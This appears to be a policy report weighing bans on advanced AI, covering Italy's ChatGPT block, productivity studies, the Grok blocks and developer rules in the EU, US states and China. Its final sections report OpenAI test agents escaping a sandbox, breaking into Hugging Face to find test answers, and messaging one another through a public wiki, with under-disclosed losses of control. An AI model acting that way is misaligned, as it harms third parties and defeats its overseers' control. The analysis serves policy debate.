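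Chinese researchers are interested in AI that improves itself, the first of the bill's precursors. IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026) reports that a paper by a group of them sets out five stages towards it, and describes the shortage of computing power that holds such work back. The paper is only a roadmap, but given that interest, it is hard to believe that research would stop worldwide because American companies had to stop.

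How much this matters depends on how long the ban lasts. The United States is ahead, so a short pause there would delay the most capable models by about as long as rivals needed to catch up. The sponsors also want the United States to use export controls on chips, which could lengthen the delay. Under a permanent American ban, a rival that kept going would eventually overtake the United States, and Americans would then face the danger with no say over the developer. The bill instructs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not any were reached. The United States would then have given up something it might have traded for Chinese restraint.

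An American law would have a much greater effect than Italy's block on ChatGPT, because many of the leading developers are American companies. Italy's block cut off users but stopped no training. Supporters can also argue that other governments fear losing control of AI, and that a country is more credible in asking others to stop if it has already stopped itself. No country has tried this, and whether China would stop in response is a matter of judgement.

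A country outside the agreement that makes its own chips would be the hardest case for enforcement. Trade restrictions would slow the country down. If they failed, the members would have to accept the breach or threaten force, and threatening a nuclear power with force carries catastrophic risks.

### Power in the hands of the enforcers

The American department would be less powerful than the unchecked global enforcer that Dean Ball feared, but it would still see companies' plans, supervise the destruction of forbidden systems and decide who could build advanced AI. A president could use these powers to favour friendly companies or punish critical ones. If the armed forces or intelligence agencies could continue the work in secret, a ban would give them a monopoly.

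Supporters of a ban can reply that a company in control of a superintelligence would also hold power that no election or court could restrain. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is decades away or impossible, because a ban would give the government its powers immediately.

Precise rules reduce the danger. If the law sets a limit of 10^25 operations, officials have little room for favouritism because a judge can check the count. A law covering whatever "could lead to" superintelligence leaves them a great deal of room, so the bill's vague list gives the government more power and makes compliance harder. A narrower law would need to bind public laboratories as well as private ones, and let developers challenge officials' decisions before judges who could see the evidence.

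### What a ban gives up

The three parts of the bill would sacrifice very different benefits. A literal ban on precursors could take away products that people use now, including the general models on which AI medical scribes are built. The pause would leave existing products available but delay better ones. The prohibition on superintelligence would give up only future benefits, though these could be enormous, because a system that surpassed human scientists might cure diseases that they cannot.

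The harm a ban could do depends on its length. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about eight billion. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would immediately end all death. A one-year pause would then allow 60 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, while extinction would kill eight billion people. The pause would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A smaller reduction would justify it if, more realistically, superintelligence prevented only some deaths, or if future generations were counted too.

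But a delay would reduce the risk only if researchers used the year to make AI safer and rivals didn't use it to catch up. If neither condition held, the pause would have downsides but no benefits.

The same calculation gives a much weaker case for a permanent ban. Everyone now alive will eventually die without the imagined cure, so someone who counted only present people might accept a high risk of extinction to obtain it. Supporters of a permanent ban can reply that future people count too, that the cure may not come, or that safer specialised AI would provide most of the benefits. They can also argue that no company may risk other people's lives without their consent. This last argument supports the Statement's condition of strong public support, but a ban with that condition could end.

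### Code, weights and free speech

A ban on generative AI could conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects the source code of computer programs because programmers use code to exchange ideas. But a year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order was aimed at what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed.

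A limit on training computation would probably be the easiest part of a ban to defend, since it restricts an industrial process rather than a message. It is less clear whether a ban on publishing weights could be defended. Weights are long lists of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, which makes them closer to the DVD program, but researchers do study and discuss them. A law that forbade models to produce text on particular subjects would be harder to defend, because American courts usually demand a very strong justification for restricting speech based on its content.

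Limits on research papers would face the most resistance. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The case suggests that a court might allow secrecy when the danger is extreme, but that such an order does little once several people know the secret. An international agreement that restricted AI research would face both the legal hurdle and the difficulty of containing knowledge that had already spread.

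### Acting before it is too late

Supporters of an early ban argue that governments may lose the ability to impose one. A technology is easiest to stop while it needs huge numbers of chips, few companies have it and little else depends on it. Cheaper training, published weights and widespread use would weaken these advantages. Scher and colleagues believed their proposed agreement would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

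METR's study makes the argument more urgent. At twice the earlier pace, a year's progress takes six months, and METR's range implies between about four and nine months. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This projection is based on one company's recent record, and AISI notes that progress could slow as well as accelerate. But AISI also warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and develop safeguards, so a legislature that waited for clear evidence might get it too late to act on it.

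This is a better argument for creating the power to stop AI development than for using it immediately. A register of large chip installations, trained inspectors and legal authority to halt a training run all take time to establish. They would help enforce a ban, a pause or a licence. Mistakes in setting them up would do much less harm than mistakenly outlawing every model that can assist with research.

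Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026. He opposes a general pause but wants the government to have the power to block risky training. He has a commercial interest in avoiding a general pause, although a power to block training would restrict Anthropic too. His proposal would give up fewer benefits than the bill and give rivals less opportunity to catch up, because safe projects could continue. However, officials would have to recognise a dangerous training run before the model exists. They can apply the bill's limit of 10^25 operations by counting the operations in a training plan, but to predict what the finished model will do, they would need evidence that the developer holds and a test that may not yet exist.

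## What happened when governments banned an AI service?

No country has imposed a ban on the scale that Sanders and Casar or Scher and colleagues propose, but some governments have blocked individual services. The best-documented case is Italy's block on ChatGPT, which lasted four weeks in spring 2023. The block began suddenly and neighbouring countries imposed no similar block, so economists had a rare chance to measure what people lose when a chatbot becomes unavailable.

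### Italy's bargain with OpenAI

On 30 March 2023 the president of Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision on the case, states that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), which reproduces the authority's announcement in English, gives two more reasons for the order: OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, and it appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. The company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

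According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data, and the company responded by blocking those users itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. Enforcement therefore depended on the company wanting to keep its European customers and being able to tell which of them were in Italy, rather than on the authority having the technical means to block a website.

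Less than two weeks later, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the terms for lifting the block. OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used personal data, and show Italians the explanation before they signed up. It had to let people object to the use of their data in training, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and let them demand the correction of false statements about them. If a correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on either consent or "legitimate interest". Under EU law, legitimate interest allows a company to process data without consent when its reasons outweigh the effect on the person.

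Italian users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI also had to introduce a proper age check by the end of September that would exclude children under 13, and older children who didn't have a parent's consent. The formal decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), required a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their personal data for training.

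ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the ban. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had created an online opt-out form, expanded its privacy policy and added a page for returning Italian users that linked to an explanation of ChatGPT's training. OpenAI applied the changes across Europe, so the Italian regulator also won concessions for users in other European countries. DW quoted the authority as welcoming "enhanced transparency and rights for European users".

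Anyone could check most of these concessions by visiting the website, but answering the remaining questions would have required access to OpenAI's records. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *At the speed of AI* that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the personal data it had already used for training, or would delete it on request. When ChatGPT returned, its age check relied on the age users typed in. ChatGPT could still make false statements about people, though they could now complain when they found one.

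The authority continued its investigation alongside a European task force but did not issue its decision until November 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's return. It had lifted the ban, its strongest means of pressure, before resolving its most serious question, which was about the training data.

### What the block cost programmers

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It keeps a public, time-stamped record of activity on open projects, and many users list their country. Researchers can therefore compare how Italians' activity changed when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy with how activity changed elsewhere over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if Italian activity would otherwise have followed the same trend as activity in the comparison countries.

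Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while the block was still in force. A year later they replaced it with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed developers for four months in *Beyond Code* (2025).

| Study | GitHub users | Italy compared with | Period |
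|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | Austria and France | Two working days before the block and two after it began, then three later days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |

The abstract of the 2023 study reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block, but the study offers only weak evidence that they did half as much work. The figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On an average day, only about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The same users showed no significant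 change in their total activity or in the amount of code they submitted, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change in any of these measures. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three working days.

With the larger sample, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. When they split users by account age, those who had joined in 2017 or later did more work without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about two percentage points, against an average of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Experienced users closed fewer "issues" (reported faults and requests), but that result was only marginally significant and weakened further when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

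Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this to ChatGPT often being wrong about code in 2023 and beginners having trouble noticing. They cite an experiment in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may also simply have distracted beginners. Some of the extra output may also have come from longer days, since a measure of the newer users' working hours in their appendix rises by about 16%.

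Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted the projects each developer started, the changes each saved and the changes each proposed to others, and found that the total fell by 6.4% during the block. Among newcomers, the quarter of users with the most recent accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant decline.

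Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% increase in "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code. This claim is harder to accept, because sharing did not fall significantly during the block. It was higher after the block than in the weeks before it, but developers had ChatGPT in both periods. The researchers suggest that the tool's return freed up time for helping others, but it is unclear why the tool had not freed up that time before the block.

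### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues think Kreitmeir and Raschky studied too short a period, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding and testing that last longer than a few days. But Bonabi's team estimates a fall of 8.7% in the first week alone, larger than the 6.4% for the whole block. That week includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change, so the length of the study can't be the main reason the two results differ.

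The choice of comparison is a more likely explanation. Eight weeks of earlier activity give a steadier baseline than four days, and the comparison countries differ. The studies also measure activity differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly record whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues count every action. A programmer who saves three changes instead of ten would still count as active in the first study. This may matter less than it seems, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they use counts. The studies also define beginners differently, with one including people who had been on GitHub for six years and the other looking at the newest quarter of accounts.

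The longer study's week-by-week estimates show a clear fall in the first week, almost none in the third and a less certain one in the fourth. The fourth week contained Liberation Day, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but the holiday fell on a Tuesday, and this adjustment misses anyone who also took the Monday off.

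The evidence points to a modest short-term drop in activity, probably of less than 10%. It is unclear whether beginners did better or worse without ChatGPT. None of the studies measures the value of the code, and a programmer who saves fewer changes may have done less work or made fewer mistakes that needed fixing.

### How many people got round it?

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so someone in Italy can appear to a website to be in France. To find out whether Italians used such tools, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries whose earlier search patterns resembled Italy's. Searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 percentage points on Google's relative scale on 3 April, the first Monday of the block, and by an average of 20.6 points over the working week. The number of people using unlisted entry points to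 Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%.

These figures show that people looked for a way round the block, but not how many found one. Some people who searched may have given up, and Google's scale does not measure the number of users. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so evasion was probably easier at home than in an office.

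Evasion makes the harm from losing ChatGPT look smaller, because some of the Italians in the data still had access. Bonabi and colleagues calculated their first-week figure to deal with this problem, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN so early. But the search data suggest that interest in VPNs was highest that week.

Italians could also switch to other tools, such as GitHub Copilot, which completes lines of code. Bonabi and colleagues doubt that many people replaced ChatGPT with Copilot, because they found similar losses in projects that used programming languages Copilot fully supported and in projects that used other languages. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, was also still available in Italy, although their paper states that Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot. The studies therefore measure the effect of blocking one popular service, which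 is likely to be smaller than the effect of losing generative AI altogether.

### Grok and sexual images

Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. People had been using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. The social network X, where much of this happened, announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block after about two weeks. Indonesia lifted its block after about three weeks and warned that it could block Grok again.

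The change did not fully work. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still obtained sexualised pictures of people, even when they had told it that the person did not consent. It is hard to know how much the two blocks contributed to the new limits, because authorities in Britain and California opened investigations in the same weeks. As in Italy, a government could confirm that the company had announced a safeguard much sooner than it could confirm that the safeguard worked.

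The European Union has since amended its AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The ban's start date, 2 December 2026, is too recent for any evidence of its effects. The EU's AI Office, which enforces rules on prohibited practices and on general models, can require a developer to withdraw a model.

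Regulators can easily apply such a ban to an app that exists only to undress people in photographs. It is harder to apply to a general image generator that usually refuses such requests but sometimes complies. If a single forbidden image put the whole system in breach, hardly any developer could safely offer an image generator. If regulators instead asked whether the developer had taken adequate precautions, the ban would work much like a duty of process.

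Proof is also difficult. An image does not show whether the person in it agreed, so an investigator has to ask that person or look at how the picture was made. Consent is irrelevant to child abuse material, but in many countries a tester who produced it to check a model would commit a crime unless the law made an exception.

### Why a lasting ban would be different

OpenAI complied quickly because Italy would let it resume service if it met certain conditions. A company cannot end a permanent ban by improving its product, so it has more reason to challenge the ban in court or leave the country. A pause gives a government some of the same leverage if a developer can meet the conditions for lifting it on its own, but no developer could do that with the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence.

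A worldwide ban would also change how people evade it. Italians could use a VPN because ChatGPT was still running in other countries. If every country shut such services down, a VPN would be useless, and people would have to rely on model weights they had already downloaded or on illegal services.

The losses from a long ban could be larger or smaller than the studies suggest. Part of the loss in Italy may have been time people spent looking for a way round the block, and over the years they would find other tools and relearn old skills. But they would also miss every later improvement. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, and few businesses had built their work around it, so a sudden block now would interrupt far more work than it did then.

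Like Italy's order, the blocks on Grok left developers free to train new models. These cases therefore don't show whether developers would obey a limit on training, whether inspectors would catch those who didn't, or whether the limit would make a catastrophe less likely. Even the effects of Italy's block have been only partly measured. Economists have estimated how much less code Italians wrote, but not what they gained in privacy.

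## What does the law already require of developers, and is it enforced?

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 under a general privacy law, because the EU had no rules written for developers of general models. The EU and California now have such rules in force, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. These laws deal mainly with catastrophes, so a developer could meet the safety duties in all four jurisdictions and still sell a model that often gets facts wrong.

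Most of the table below follows the July 2026 update of METR's summary of the four laws. The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All developers of general models on the EU market; safety duties normally apply above 10^25 training operations | Developers that have used 10^26 or more operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California |
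| Which risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | The same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by autonomous AI; loss of control. The harm must reach more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | As in California | As in California |
| What developers must write or publish | Safety framework and a report on each model, both for the AI Office; public summaries only where necessary | Public safety framework; public report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state every three months | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
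| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Similar to California's |
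| Start | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

### What the EU demands

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it for regulators and for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these basic duties. The AI Act's list of what developers must tell a customer, such as a scribe company, doesn't include an error rate.

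Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above the 10^25 threshold, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

Developers don't have to sign the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accepted its chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined to sign and must prove by other means that it complies with the Act. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office and follow it. Before putting a high-risk model on the EU market, it must also submit a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Office therefore receives much more information than the public.

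The Code's incident rules cover much smaller harms than the American laws do. A developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must trace the chain of events and identify the root cause.

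### What the American states demand

SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside experts and protects its model weights. The state can fine the developer for breaking commitments in that framework, for failing to publish a required document or for making certain false statements about catastrophic risk. Promises that companies used to make voluntarily are now binding, but the state has fewer commitments to enforce if a developer puts fewer in its framework.

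The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. This is a reasonable argument for letting developers choose their own methods, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk to accept, a decision the EU requires them to justify to a regulator in the model report.

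Employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken its framework. SB 53 protects Californian staff who work on risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. Developers must also give risk staff a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. One of Illinois's protections does not specify who may receive a disclosure, so METR thinks it may also cover employees who go to the press.

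New York's law is close to California's but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most critical incidents. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline. It will also require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state, and can charge them $1,000 a day if they haven't filed. Illinois will add the independent audit in 2028. The audit will check whether a developer has followed the required procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

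The maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California. The EU's ceiling is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million. California's ceiling is $1 million per violation, which the same developer would earn in less than 20 minutes. California's fines are unlikely to deter a leading developer unless the state can prove a great many violations, although the publicity might deter it.

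### Rules that reach ordinary mistakes

Suppose an AI medical scribe records the wrong drug and the patient falls ill. One injury is far below the American threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries. If the patient died, the developer of the underlying model might have to report the death under the EU Code, but only if it found out, and that duty would not require it to prevent such mistakes. Other laws would have to deal with ordinary errors like this one.

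Data protection law helps when the error concerns a real person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. A patient's record is personal data, so the rule covers a wrong drug entered there, although the duty falls mainly on the hospital that keeps the record. The rule also covers chatbots. In 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his sons. But the rule does not help someone whom a chatbot misinforms about a drug's usual dose, because that is not a statement about an identifiable person.

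Consumer law forbids businesses to mislead their customers. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas used it against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to tell customers how it calculates such figures. The dispute was about an advertised error rate rather than a particular error, so a company that publishes no error rate is harder to pursue in this way.

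Some American states are now trying to use the law against chatbots' harmful answers themselves. At least eight had sued OpenAI by November 2026 (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

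Since 2 August 2026, the EU's new transparency rules have required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes (images, video or audio that AI has made or altered) to carry a label. A chatbot that identifies itself as AI complies with these rules even if it then gives a false answer.

The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. However, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's most direct rule on accuracy will start long after the rules on catastrophic risk.

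### China's tests of what a model says

China regulates outputs much more closely. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must take effective steps to make outputs more accurate and reliable, and their services may not generate content that threatens state power or conflicts with "core socialist values". A company that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the problem through further training or other measures, and inform the authorities.

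Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in practice works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. These thresholds oblige developers of general models to achieve particular results, which Western lawmakers have mostly avoided requiring. Most content classed as unacceptable is political, discriminatory or a violation of someone's rights. Inaccuracy matters mainly for sensitive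 services such as medical information.

A government can therefore set measurable limits on a general model's answers if it is willing to decide which answers are acceptable. Democracies have good reasons not to let officials make that decision for political speech, but those reasons hardly apply to the names of drugs. China's measures have a gap too, because they don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

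### Europe's first questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over developers of general models on 2 August 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it can demand documents, evaluate a model or have experts evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, for giving false or incomplete answers and for refusing access to a model. Before ordering changes, the Commission normally holds a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

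Rules in force since 10 August let developers see the Commission's file and respond in writing to preliminary findings before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office prefers to talk to developers first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers available if discussions are not enough. Discussions take fewer resources than investigations and can fix a problem sooner, but outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator that takes no formal action is persuading companies to improve or accepting what they say.

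The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Some reports give later dates because officials spoke about the requests several times afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed them in an interview published on 26 August and then in a LinkedIn post at the weekend. The Commission spoke to reporters about them on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

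Reports also differ on which companies received which requests. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026). But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on the interview with Virkkunen, ties that number to questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, so the number questioned about catastrophic risk is probably well below 30. The Commission did not name any of the recipients.

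The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a first request faces no immediate fine, but the Commission can then send a second request that carries a fine. AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

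Virkkunen said in August that the requests did not go to every developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. By October the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the two companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

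The AI Office has few people to examine the answers. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 in the safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, out of over 140 in the whole office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety and compliance units together had 71 people, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027.

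It is hard to say how many people would be enough. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general models by 2030. A few dozen specialists can read a handful of safety frameworks closely, but they would struggle to run their own tests on every new version of every leading model.

Before August, the office could only ask for access to models, and The Next Web reports that it and its outside evaluators struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

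### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to get online. They then used stolen login details and another unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers and look for the answers to the test.

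The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to California's lawsuit, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is fewer than the thousand or more that Senator Sanders mentioned in support of his bill. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found that they had not affected its other public models, datasets or software.

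Developers often test models without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Protection then depends on the sandbox and the people monitoring it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that both failed. It states that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

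OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, less than two weeks before the EU's enforcement powers began. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that legislators had learned of it "from a corporate blog".

The case also exposed uncertainty about what the AI Act covers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI's agents ran at least partly on experimental models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing.

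The Commission has a fairly good answer. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use, and the Code tells them to guard against a model that tries to steal its own weights. The Next Web also reports that one of the two models involved was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI could reply that the duty on development risks applies only to a model that already meets the definition. If a court accepted that argument, the Act might apply least to the most dangerous phase of a model's life.

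The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz to leave messages for one another. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. Without knowing when the Commission received the incident report, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the deadline or whether the Commission took it seriously.

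### Below California's threshold

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. But the state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, as Pho found in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

The law's definitions largely explain this. A loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack by autonomous AI can count as a catastrophe only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage, which involved five datasets, was far below $1 billion.

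The law's one other category fits the events better. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking ability is designed to provoke an escape from the test. They could also argue that the agents' ability to break out and attack another company for days is fairly good evidence of greater risk.

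The narrow definition was a choice, since an earlier bill had a broader reporting rule. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had previously written SB 1047, which was vetoed. SB 1047's rule would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

High reporting thresholds spare companies and officials from many trivial reports, which a regulator with few staff may prefer, but they are a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare and too harmful to be the main source of lessons. An AI agent that escapes containment but does little damage is a similar near miss.

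### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a San Francisco court.

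The complaint accuses OpenAI of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about how carefully it tested them. It describes other attacks by the company's agents, including attacks on OpenAI's own systems and on foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint also alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and heavily edited documents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

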